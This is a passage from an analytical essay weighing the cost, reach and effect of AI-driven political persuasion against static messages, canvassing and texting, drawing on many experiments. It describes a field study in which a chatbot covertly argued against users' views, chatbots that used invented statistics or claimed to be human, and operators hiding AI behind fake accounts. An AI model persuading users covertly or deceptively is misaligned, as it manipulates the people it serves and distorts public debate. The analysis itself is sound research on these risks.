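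An average of zero doesn't rule out the 0.05 pp effect that Chen and colleagues assumed for advertisements, because experiments can't detect an effect that small. If opinion were evenly split, an experiment would need about 16 million people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Researchers could reduce that number by adjusting for what they already know about each person, but it would still be very large. The $100 estimate is therefore nearly impossible to check directly. If the true effect were 0.01 pp, no field experiment could distinguish it from 0.05 pp, but the cost of changing one mind would be $500.

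Turnout is easier to study because public records show who voted, and the published costs are lower. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported $19 per additional vote for door-to-door canvassing. In the six-city canvassing drives of 2001, pay came to $1.25 per contact and turnout rose by 7.1 pp among people whom canvassers reached, so each extra vote cost about $18 in wages. Text messages are far cheaper per person but have a far smaller effect. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds* describes research in which texts raised turnout in the 2018 midterms by 0.25 pp. At the 7 cents per person that the Wisconsin campaign paid, each extra vote would cost $28.

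A campaign choosing between turnout and persuasion would compare how much each adds to its margin. Getting a supporter to the polls adds one vote, and persuading an opponent's voter to switch adds two. At $74 per switcher, AI dialogue would cost $37 per vote of margin, about twice as much as canvassing for turnout. At $237 per switcher, it would cost about $119. A campaign could still have reason to pay more for persuasion, because canvassing for turnout only helps if the campaign knows who its supporters are, and only a limited number of them might stay at home.

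### Estimates from other experiments

Some published estimates are thousands of times lower because they leave out the cost of finding listeners. In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) had 33 people debate GPT-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive OpenAI model. In the most persuasive version, three copies of the model worked together to combine personal details with invented statistics. These debates cost 0.449 cents each, and participants moved toward the model's side in 51 percent of them, which works out to less than a cent per person moved.

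That figure counts any movement on a seven-point scale, and there was no control group whose movement could be subtracted, so it isn't a cost per persuaded person in the sense Chen and colleagues use. The margin of error on the 51 percent was 17 points. Participants also spent an average of an hour and 45 minutes on six debates and reading tasks, or about 17 minutes on each. At $12 an hour, that time would be worth about $3.50 per debate, nearly 800 times the inference cost.

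Timm and colleagues also estimated that $100 would pay for debates with about 300,000 people. That would require a much cheaper setup than the one that persuaded people most, which cost 0.449 cents per debate. At that price, $100 would buy about 22,000 debates, and 300,000 would cost roughly $1,350. Either sum is trivial for a national campaign, but neither includes the cost of getting 300,000 people to debate a chatbot.

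The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues allow a cost comparison between AI and human persuaders that includes the listener's time. They measured average movement on a 100-point scale, so the cost can be calculated per point but not per person persuaded. In their first experiment, AI moved listeners 12.9 points and members of the public moved them 4.7. Listeners were paid about £2.80 per conversation in either case. Allowing 10p for computing, AI cost about 22p per point. Members of the public were paid another £2.80 per conversation, which brought their cost to £1.19 per point. AI was therefore about five times as cost-effective, even though it only halved the price of a conversation.

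In another of their experiments, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, talking with AI raised the average donation by 21.3p, and talking with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6p. The median conversation lasted ten minutes, so a listener's time cost about £2. Each additional pound donated therefore cost more than £9 with AI and about £380 with canvassers paid £140 an hour. A charity that had to buy its listeners' time at this rate would lose money either way. Donors in ordinary life can give more than £1, but they would be giving their own money instead of a bonus they had just received.

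Shoppers have often come to the chatbot already. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether a chatbot could steer people toward sponsored books. When the chatbot tried to persuade them, 61 percent chose a sponsored book, compared with 22 percent in the condition with the lowest rate. Choosing at random would have given 20 percent. If a conversation costs 5 to 12 cents and the shopper arrives unprompted, each additional sponsored choice costs about 13 to 31 cents. People give up much less by switching books than by changing their politics, but a seller can recover that cost on a single sale.

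## Is dialogue a greater new risk than better written messages?

Language models make leaflets cheaper to write as well as conversations cheaper to hold. Anyone who thinks dialogue is the main new persuasion risk has to explain why the savings on leaflets matter less. The argument has four premises:

1. Good static messages already cost very little per reader, so automating the writing saves little.
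2. Efforts to make a single message more persuasive bring diminishing returns.
3. Dialogue changes people's views more than a static message does.
4. Dialogue used to take up a human persuader's time with every listener, and it no longer does.

If all four are true, dialogue is where language models change persuasion most.

McKenna's draft paper *Sophistry on Steroids* makes a philosophical version of the argument that doesn't require AI to persuade better than people do. It takes a position between Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who worries about "hyper-persuasive" AI, and skeptics who expect AI to add little to existing mass persuasion. McKenna argues that there may be a limit to how persuadable people are, because they look for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or doesn't have their interests at heart. McKenna's worry is that anyone with the money and technology to build persuasive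 AI can easily deploy it on a mass scale, so a few powerful actors could supply most of the arguments that people use to discuss public questions. McKenna thinks this would be a problem even if the AI offered only genuine evidence and reasons.

This version of the argument assumes only that a machine can persuade about as well as a person at far lower cost. That applies to AI-written articles as well as chatbots, so singling out dialogue requires a further premise, that static messages were already cheap. Newspapers and broadcasters have long put the same arguments in front of millions of people, but they couldn't answer each person's objections.

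### Cheaper and better messages

Suppose a campaign pays a writer $5,000 for a message and then spends 5 cents per person to show it to a million people. The writing costs half a cent per person. If a model wrote the message for free, the campaign's total cost would fall by about 9 percent.

The saving is much larger if the campaign wants many versions of a message. A thousand versions at $5,000 each, with a thousand readers apiece, would cost $5 per reader to write, and a model would remove nearly all of that cost. How much this matters depends on whether tailored messages work better than general ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear benefit when OpenAI's GPT-4 tailored a message to what participants had said about themselves at the start of a survey. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg,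 Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of giving models personal information, which on average added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5 points on a 100-point scale. Some experiments have found a larger benefit. McKenna describes one in which GPT-4 debated as persuasively as human opponents without personal information and more persuasively with it. So far, the evidence suggests that tailored messages, on which models save the most money, are only slightly more persuasive than general ones.

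The evidence for diminishing returns comes from *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on 25,982 US adults recruited in April and May 2024. Some read a single message of 150 to 250 words, written by researchers or by one of 24 language models, on one of ten policy issues. The control group read nothing. A message from a model of average size, with 38 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), moved readers 5.8 points toward its position.

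In the main analysis, making a model ten times as large added about 2.9 points. A curve that flattened more quickly fitted the results somewhat better. It implied that a model ten times the assumed size of the largest ones tested would gain less than 1 point, and one a hundred times that size only 1.25 points. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the best models of the time, weren't significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters, and no model significantly outperformed the human writers. Larger models may have done better mainly because they wrote coherently and kept to the subject, and the best models already had perfect scores on that measure.

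These results are more than two years old, and size is only one way to improve a model. *Levers* found that the training developers add after a model's initial training on a large body of text can matter more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers thought were the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

However, that study tested conversations, and larger models brought diminishing returns there too. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added about 1.6 points. The evidence therefore doesn't show that single messages have reached a ceiling while dialogue keeps improving. Length is a clearer difference between the two, because a conversation can include dozens of facts and a 200-word message only a few.

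### Dialogue against a short message

The *Levers* study is the main evidence that dialogue persuades more than written messages. It covered 19 models, 707 British political issues and more than 91,000 conversations. (A correction in February 2026 superseded the widely quoted figure of nearly 77,000 participants.) People rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. They needed only two turns to be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

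Other participants read a 200-word message written by GPT-4o or by GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4o's message moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more than the message did. For GPT-4.5, the message moved people 6.9 points and a conversation moved people 3.6 points more. The paper reports these advantages as 41 and 52 percent, but the first is 48 percent when calculated from the published figures.

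The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of responding to what people say. Most people can read a 200-word message in about a minute, whereas those in conversations spent far longer on the subject and saw many more arguments. Results under different instructions to the models suggest that the extra information mattered. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to imitate deep canvassing, the method of trading stories and listening without judgment that Kalla and Broockman tested on doorsteps, were less persuasive than those given the basic instruction.

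The researchers also counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. In the preprint of the *Levers* study, each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in the persuasion effect. If the same relationship held for static messages, ten to twelve extra claims would produce the whole advantage of dialogue. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to supply information. The estimate of ten to twelve claims is rough because the relationship comes from comparing persuasion strategies that also differed in other ways. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

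### Dialogue against skilled people

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders who typed their messages. In the first experiment, the human persuaders were ordinary members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters. The second brought the debaters back after coaching, and the third used professional canvassers.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
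|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues compared the AI with skilled, well-prepared people. More than 1,100 people entered the tournament, and about the best tenth went on to face the AI. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues for the experiment and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations for various causes. Yet when the researchers estimated each person's effect separately in the first two experiments, nobody was reliably more persuasive than the AI.

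For the second experiment, 43 debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practice against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the listener's view, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward, their messages were 19 percent longer and they made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasion effect rose by about 1 point, which could easily have been chance.

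Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to replies of about 55 words and slowed it to an average of 92 seconds per reply, about as long as the debaters had taken before coaching. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6 points. Conversations with it had about as many turns as before, but it made about 12 checkable claims in each instead of 37. Listeners rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Their ratings of how well it understood them also fell, but only about half as much. Because the researchers restricted length and speed together, they couldn't tell which mattered more.

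An AI working at human speed is therefore about as persuasive as a coached elite debater. It can replace labor that was scarce as well as expensive, since no campaign could hire a champion debater for every voter. Working at its own speed, it gains another 4 points, which a campaign couldn't get by hiring better people because they can't type that fast. The extra speed also makes better use of the listener's time, which is the main resource a conversation uses. In an average conversation, the slowed-down AI kept the listener waiting for nearly ten minutes in total, while the unrestricted version began its replies in under a second.

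Some of the AI's lead came from the rules of the experiment. The human persuaders couldn't paste in text or start typing while they waited for an answer. A campaign could give its staff prepared replies, which would let them deliver more facts per minute. Human persuaders may also do better in person or with someone who already knows them.

### Dialogue against a fuller text

If AI persuades better than people because it makes more claims, a static text containing the same claims might persuade as well as a conversation. In March 2025, Chen and colleagues' chatbots were no more persuasive than video advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds. Three studies have compared chatbots with written material with similar content.

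Argyle and colleagues ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration and one on teachers' political views in the classroom. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (2026), Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues tested prebunking, which means refuting a false claim before people encounter it. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (2025), Sehgal, Rai and colleagues tried to persuade parents to vaccinate their children against human papillomavirus, which can cause cancer. The table compares these experiments with the *Levers* study.

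| Study | Static text | Dialogue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Levers* study | 200 words | Seven turns and nine minutes on average | Dialogue ahead by 2.9 to 3.6 points |
| Argyle and colleagues | One message with similar arguments | Six turns, lasting a few minutes at most | No clear difference |
| Linegar and colleagues | An article | A scripted chat based on the same article | No clear difference in belief in rumors |
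| Sehgal and colleagues | 589 to 680 words, shown for at least three minutes | At least three minutes, in which the chatbot wrote an average of 821 or 373 words | Static text had the largest estimated effect |

Argyle and colleagues expected interaction to increase persuasion because people would think harder about an argument if they had to respond to it. They tested conversations in which GPT-4 argued its case directly and others in which it used motivational interviewing, a therapy technique that uses questions to help people find their own reasons to change. To check that the direct conversations and the single messages made similar arguments, they compared one-sentence summaries of each, written by a model. The two were about equally persuasive. Motivational interviewing, which offered no new information, was often the least persuasive approach and had no detectable effect on attitudes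 to immigration.

The effects in these experiments were small, between 2.5 and 4 points, so an advantage of 41 to 52 percent, as reported in the *Levers* study, would come to only 1 to 2 points. Argyle and colleagues estimated that they could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 points or more. Their result is good evidence against a gain of 3 points from a short conversation, but they could have missed a proportional advantage similar to the one in *Levers*. They also warned that longer or repeated conversations might have different effects.

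The Caltech-led experiment by Linegar and colleagues gave chatbot users and readers closely matched information. Shortly before the 2024 US election, 5,432 registered voters were assigned to discuss with a chatbot or read about rumors of voter fraud or of errors in the voter rolls. The chatbot followed a script and drew its arguments from the article that other participants read, with some added facts about election security. Control participants chatted or read about other subjects. Everyone then read real articles that spread the rumors. Prebunking reduced agreement with the rumors by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the effect was still 0.20 points in a follow-up survey after the election.

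Linegar and colleagues report that the article and the chatbot had similar effects on belief in rumors, while the chatbot had the larger estimated effect on trust in the election. But they gave the article to only 624 people and the chatbot to 4,808, because they were mainly interested in the chatbot. Scaling their published margin of error to groups of those sizes suggests that they would have needed a difference of nearly 0.5 points to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. That is larger than the whole effect of prebunking, so they could easily have missed it if the chatbot were twice as effective as the article. The script also kept the chatbot from arguing as freely as the models in the *Levers* study.

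The vaccination trial is stronger evidence against an advantage for dialogue. Sehgal and colleagues assigned about 325 parents to each of four groups. One group read official health information from their own country, two talked with GPT-4o, and the fourth received nothing. The chatbot was given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating, so it could tailor its case from the start. Compared with receiving nothing, the official text raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations. The chatbot raised it by 0.48 at its usual length and by 0.33 when limited to three sentences per message. After 45 days, only the effect of the official text was still detectable.

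The shorter chat gave parents less than half as much text as the longer one and had a smaller effect, which fits the view that much of the effect comes from information. The trial was too small to rule out a modest advantage for either format. It also didn't test dialogue at its best, since three minutes is far less than the 14 minutes people typically spent in the 2026 experiments. Conversations also demanded more of participants. Between 33 and 39 people in each chatbot group started the survey but left before answering the main question, compared with nine in the group that read the official text.

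*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between interactive and one-message experiments in how persuasive AI was relative to people, but it included only four interactive experiments and eight one-message ones. If dialogue makes both AI and people more persuasive, that comparison won't show it.

Some evidence suggests that the exchange itself makes AI more persuasive. The slowed-down AI in the 2026 experiments moved people nearly 10 points with an average of only about 350 words per conversation, while the 200-word messages in the *Levers* study moved people 6 or 7. The experiments used different models and issues, and the debaters had picked their issues because they were easy to argue, so the gap may have other causes. A better test would give one group a conversation and another group all of the AI's claims in a single text.

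At the AI's usual length, that text would run to nearly 1,800 words, and few people would read a political leaflet that long. Participants in the *Levers* study stayed for seven turns when two would have earned them the same fee. Even if interaction doesn't make an argument more persuasive, it may get people to read much more of it.

### From a larger effect to a greater risk

A more persuasive method isn't necessarily a greater risk, because it may reach fewer people for the same money. As with video advertisements, there is a break-even point. If dialogue has R times the effect of a static message and costs k times as much per contact, and a share q of recipients read the message as carefully as survey participants do, dialogue has the greater effect per dollar when

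R/k > q.

With R at 1.5, a conversation that costs twice as much as a message has more effect for the same money unless more than 75 percent of recipients read the message carefully. If the conversation costs ten times as much, the threshold falls to 15 percent. The texting campaign before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election sent 55 texts for every conversation, even by the more favorable count, which puts the threshold at 2.7 percent. If a larger share of voters would have read a persuasive text carefully, the campaign could have had more effect by sending everyone that text and holding no conversations.

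Even if a conversation had three times the effect of a message, the threshold in the Wisconsin case would be only 5.5 percent. Whether a larger effect means a greater risk therefore depends mostly on how many people ignore static messages. Chen and colleagues asked experts what share of its survey effect a video advertisement keeps, and the estimates varied widely, with a median of 14 percent. If written messages keep about as much, most of those experts would probably expect them to have more effect per dollar than a conversation that costs 55 times as much. But text is easier to skip than a video that viewers have to sit through, so the figure for a political text could be low enough to favor dialogue.

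Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, makes the more general point that the impact of digital content depends on how many people see it and how much it persuades each of them. Audience size tends to vary far more than the effect per person. A 50 percent advantage in persuasiveness is large in an experiment, but one post can easily have a thousand times the audience of another.

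Dialogue may still matter more than its average effect suggests if it wins over people whom other methods don't persuade. In the first two 2026 experiments, 48 percent of listeners who initially opposed a position supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked with human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI's lead was greater among people who knew less about the issue. A campaign gains the most from converting opponents, but it would first have to get them to talk, whereas these participants were paid to take part.

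For a company whose chatbot people already use, k is close to 1, so dialogue has the greater effect per dollar even if everyone reads the static message. McKenna's concern about a few powerful actors fits this case well, because only a handful of companies have such an audience. Conversations no longer need human labor, but this is a weaker reason for concern about a campaign that has to pay for each listener's attention.

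### Flooding feeds with cheap text

Others think the quantity of machine-made content is the larger danger. Columbia SIPA Institute of Global Politics' *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026) describes an era of "ambient synthetic content" on most social media sites, much of it designed to catch attention or rank high in search results. An operator who fills feeds with such content doesn't need to win an argument with anyone, because readers who see hundreds of accounts repeat a claim in different words may conclude that many people believe it.

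This challenges the premise that automating static messages saves little. The premise holds for one advertisement with a million viewers. But someone running hundreds of fake accounts needs thousands of different posts, because platforms and readers would notice copies. Each post may have few readers, so writing is a large part of the cost. In the example based on Goldstein and colleagues' formula, a language model halved the cost of a post even with a person reviewing every draft, and an operator who skipped the review would save nearly the entire cost.

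Making posts cheaper to produce doesn't give people more time to read them, however. If someone reads a hundred posts a day and an operator's share rises from one to three, that person sees two more of its posts, for a few seconds each. Even that requires getting past a ranking system that favors whatever people engage with. Misleading posts were cheap and plentiful before language models, and many found no audience. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect AI to reinforce people's existing habits more than it changes them. They think most people will continue to consume little political news, and that durably changing public opinion on a large scale will remain difficult.

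Their reasoning also counts against dialogue, since people who avoid political news are unlikely to volunteer for a political conversation. But a conversation holds a listener's attention for minutes, and experiments have measured its effect on opinions. There is less evidence that flooding changes minds. Flooding could still do serious harm in other ways, such as making reliable information harder to find, which a persuasion experiment wouldn't detect.

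An operator can also combine dialogue and static messages. An automated account can reply to people already arguing in a comment thread, so the operator doesn't have to pay to recruit them. Other readers can then see the exchange as a static message. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI already writes posts in political forums, and that users call on chatbots to join public debates. They also note that platforms' identity checks may limit whom AI can reach. Keeping fake accounts open could cost an operator more than generating their posts.

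## How many people can be drawn into a conversation?

Cheaper conversations help a campaign only while it can still find people who will talk. The number of people it persuades is

people persuaded = people invited × opt-in rate × persuasion effect.

If a campaign texts a million voters and one in a hundred holds a conversation, it reaches 10,000 people. If those conversations raise support among them by 5 percentage points, the campaign gains 500 supporters. Texting more voters tends to lower the share who hold a conversation, because some people are much more willing to talk than others.

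Audience saturation is the point at which further spending reaches few new people willing to listen. Suppose a campaign can rank a million voters by how likely they are to accept an invitation, each invitation costs 7 cents, and every conversation has an effect of 5 percentage points. Leaving out the cost of computing, the campaign might face costs like these:

| Voters | Opt-in rate | Conversations | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded person |
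|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most willing 100,000 | 5% | 5,000 | $1.40 | $28 |
| Next 400,000 | 1% | 4,000 | $7 | $140 |
| Least willing 500,000 | 0.2% | 1,000 | $35 | $700 |

The average conversation costs $7, but each of the last thousand costs $35. If the campaign tested its invitation only on the most willing group and assumed that everyone else would respond at the same rate, it would expect 50,000 conversations and get 10,000. A campaign that can't rank voters by willingness pays about $7 per conversation from the start. It reaches saturation when it contacts the same list again, because most of the people left have already ignored it once.

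The persuasion effect may vary with the opt-in rate. In Zaller's model, people who pay little attention to politics are easier to persuade once a message reaches them. If the least willing voters in the table were three times as persuadable as the most willing, persuading one of them would cost about eight times as much as persuading one of the most willing, instead of 25 times. But reluctant people may instead be harder to persuade. Chen and colleagues' recruits from Meta, who were harder to bring into a conversation than survey-takers on Prolific, also seemed less persuadable.

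### Projections from small trials

Chen and colleagues projected how many people they could persuade by scaling up their recruitment methods. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States. On Meta's platforms, 8,253 people saw the advertisement offering $1 for a conversation, and 73 (0.9 percent) sent the chatbot at least two messages. For comparison, YouTube estimated that a month of unskippable advertisements would reach 42 million people. The first three rows of the table give the published projections, and the last two apply the same method to other figures from the study.

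| Method | Audience | Share who talk | Effect | People persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Prolific | 110,000 | 100% | 5 pp | 5,500 |
| Chatbot, paid Meta | 130 million | 0.9% | 5 pp | 57,000 |
| Video, YouTube | 42 million | – | 0.05 pp | 21,000 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta | 130 million | 0.4% | 5 pp | 25,000 |
| Video, at the experts' median transfer rate | 42 million | – | 0.7 pp | 294,000 |

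Chen and colleagues concluded that conventional persuasion was much easier to scale, even though their projection for paid Meta recruitment is nearly three times their projection for YouTube. The Meta projection is larger because they assumed that the advertisement would reach 130 million people, roughly half of American adults. For every million people reached, the chatbot would persuade about 440 and the video 500. The video figure depends on the 1 percent transfer rate. At the experts' median of 14 percent, one month of video would persuade about five times as many people as the whole Meta campaign.

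All of these projections assume constant rates. The paid Meta trial would have to grow nearly 16,000-fold and still draw in the same share of people. With only 73 conversations, sampling error alone leaves a range of about 44,000 to 71,000 persuaded voters, and saturation could take the total well below that range. Advertising systems often show an advertisement first to the people predicted to respond, so a small trial can overstate how willing the rest of the audience is. Chen and colleagues also point out that a university ran these advertisements, and that people respond more readily to survey invitations from universities than from other sponsors. They therefore describe the Meta projection as a possible upper bound. The Prolific projection assumes that every user takes part, and even then the audience is too small to matter in a national election.

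A campaign can raise its opt-in rate by offering people more in return. Without payment, 0.4 percent of the people who saw the Meta advertisement sent at least one message, compared with 1.2 percent with the $1 offer. The two trials used different advertisements and may have reached different kinds of people, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people's willingness to talk depends partly on what they get out of it.

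Even if the rates stayed constant, the number of persuaded voters would be small compared with the margin in a close state election. Arizona has between five and six million adults. If half of them saw the paid Meta advertisement, about 1,200 voters would be persuaded. Joe Biden won Arizona by about 10,500 votes in 2020. If all 1,200 switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by about 2,400. This calculation treats agreement with a tuition policy as a vote.

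### The argument from scarce attention

Several researchers expect the difficulty of reaching people to limit AI persuasion, however persuasive the models become. Tappin's rough estimate in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* is that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

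In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue more broadly that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections. They say the fear of a flood of AI misinformation rests on three premises: that AI helps people produce misleading content more than reliable content, that this content reaches people and holds their attention, and that it then persuades them. They call the second of these "the main bottleneck." During an election, voters already receive more messages than they can take in, so one more is unlikely to get much attention. Most people get their political news from a few sources they trust, and those who read misinformation often go looking for it because it fits what they already believe.

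Some of Simon and Altay's evidence is about acceptance instead. They cite an experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) in which 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months. The campaign had only small effects on turnout, but the experiment can't show what a ten-minute conversation with the same voters would have done.

In a more recent article, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that AI is persuasive in experiments and calls this the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon also doubts that people would engage with a chatbot the same way if nobody paid them. Simon expects them to discount or avoid AI that tells them things they disagree with, as they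 do with politicians and news organizations they distrust.

Tadepalli (2026) adds in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that people who volunteer for these experiments may not hold their views very strongly. If so, the experiments overstate the effect on everyone else, in addition to avoiding the problem of recruitment. Tadepalli also points to covert influence operations. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on the six-level Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many operations could generate practically unlimited text with ChatGPT, but used it to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

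The attention argument was mostly about posts and advertisements, but it is stronger for dialogue. A person can take in a slogan while scrolling past it, but a conversation takes several minutes and some typing. A more persuasive model doesn't solve this problem, because people decide whether to talk before they hear its arguments. A more engaging model might keep people talking longer, but only if they reply in the first place. The argument is weaker where people start the conversation themselves, as they do with general-purpose chatbots.

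### Dislike of AI outreach

People might also refuse a conversation because the other party is a machine. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,800 people each in the United States and the United Kingdom about campaign outreach on issues that mattered to them. They randomly varied whether the outreach they described was meant to inform or to persuade, and whether the recipient would talk with a human campaigner or an AI chatbot.

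Participants then answered questions about six outcomes: whether they would take part, how much the outreach threatened their freedom to form their own opinions, how acceptable it was, how beneficial it was, whether they would avoid future contact with campaigns, and how they viewed the organization responsible. In both countries, outreach by AI did worse than outreach by people on every outcome except willingness to take part, which is the closest of the six to an opt-in rate. Openly persuasive outreach did worse than informational outreach on the same five outcomes in the United States and on all six in the United Kingdom.

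The results suggest that people can disapprove of AI outreach without being much less likely to accept it. The experiment had about 900 people on each side of the comparison in each country, enough to reliably detect a difference of roughly 0.13 standard deviations, so a large drop in willingness would probably have been visible. But people were reacting to a description, and someone who says they might talk to a chatbot may still ignore its text. Few people may want a political conversation with any campaigner, human or AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch cite their earlier research, in which people were less willing to join a public deliberation run by an AI than one run by a person.

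People's avoidance of later messages could matter more to a campaign than their first refusal. If AI outreach makes people less willing to hear from any campaign, each round of messages leaves a smaller audience for the next, and saturation arrives sooner. Other campaigns, including those that use human volunteers, would also lose some of their audience.

An operator could try to avoid the penalty by hiding the AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch told participants about both the AI and the intent to persuade, partly because regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom are moving toward requiring disclosure. Chen and colleagues' chatbots were no more persuasive when they claimed to be human, so disclosure probably hurts a campaign more by reducing goodwill than by making the chatbot less persuasive to the people who do talk.

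### Texting in the 2026 midterms

A growing number of campaigns tried AI texting before the US midterm elections in November 2026. CBS News described the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia. Parsi was personally opposed to AI and had drafted a proposal to block new data centers that lacked local support, but he decided to use chatbots to text voters as another way to make them feel that the campaign was listening. These systems record what voters care about, and only some of them try to change anyone's mind, so counting every conversation would overstate the number of attempts at persuasion.

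Vendors say that 5 to 10 percent of recipients reply. If 10 to 20 percent of those who reply exchange ten or more texts, as at Vector Political, there would be 5 to 20 long conversations per thousand recipients. The firm's overall rate of 8 to 12 conversations per thousand texts is consistent with that range if it includes only the longer exchanges, although some people probably received more than one text. If each of those conversations had the 5-percentage-point effect that Chen and colleagues assumed, the firm's 2.5 million texts would have persuaded 1,000 to 1,500 people.

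Two weeks after the election, Tadepalli reported a lower response rate, citing CBS News. Of the voters one campaign targeted, 1.7 percent responded to its chatbot, about the same as the Wisconsin rate by Convos's count. Of those who responded, 10 to 20 percent stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand voters targeted. An hour of texting doesn't mean an hour of attention, because people do other things between texts.

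Vendors have a commercial reason to report high response rates, and a reply may be just a request to stop or a question about a polling place. Response rates may also fall as people tire of political texts. A campaign with a long enough list can still get several thousand conversations, which may be enough to matter in a local race, but it can't reach most of the electorate this way by sending more texts.

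Tadepalli also looks for signs of AI persuasion in the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans spending about 90 percent of it. If the advertisements had produced a late swing that the polls partly missed, Republicans should have done better than their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

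This is weak evidence about dialogue, because the money went to static messages and many other things could have moved voters or thrown off the polls. AI texting was also too small to detect. The 1,500 people Vector Political persuaded, on the generous assumption above, would fall within the ordinary error of a statewide poll. The response rates are more informative because they directly measure how often campaigns failed to start a conversation.

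### People who are already talking to a chatbot

In September 2026, Adam Johnson of Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours going over the midterm ballot with ChatGPT. Johnson started the conversation without being contacted first, unlike the voters Parsi's campaign was texting in the same state. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Johnson as one of a growing number of voters who use chatbots this way. Some ask about local races that get little news coverage, and others compare candidates for governor or check claims spreading online.

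The possible audience is far larger than any texting campaign's. About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42 percent of those users search for information with them, according to Pew Research Center figures published in June 2026 and cited by NPR. That is roughly one adult in five, or 55 million people, though many of them may never ask about politics. A survey by Ejaz and colleagues (2024), cited by Simon and Altay, found that 7 percent of people used generative AI for news and information about politics. The same share of American adults would be about 18 million people, or about 16 times the number of conversations Chen and colleagues project for paid Meta recruitment. The survey is two years old, so the share has probably grown.

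A company that owns a chatbot can influence these conversations without buying anyone's attention. It can change the model's training data or its system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation begins. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that companies don't disclose how they train their commercial models or how those models choose sources, which makes it hard to know what biases affect the answers. Users might not notice a slight change in which facts a chatbot mentions first.

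Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert AI persuasion in a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third did the same, then had a single conversation in which an AI argued openly. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

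Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. People open a chatbot to plan meals or look for a job, and a company that kept turning the conversation to economic policy would annoy them and reveal that it was trying to persuade them.

The covert effect is only about 1 point per person, but it applies to everyone who uses the chatbot. To match it, an operator using open conversations with an effect of 21 points would need about one person in 21, or 4.8 percent, to accept a conversation. Vector Political's texts led to a conversation about 1 percent of the time. That rate would produce an average effect of about 0.2 points across everyone on the list, a fifth of the covert effect. If a covert campaign moved 55 million people by 1 point, it would persuade 550,000 of them, nearly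 ten times Chen and colleagues' projection for Meta.

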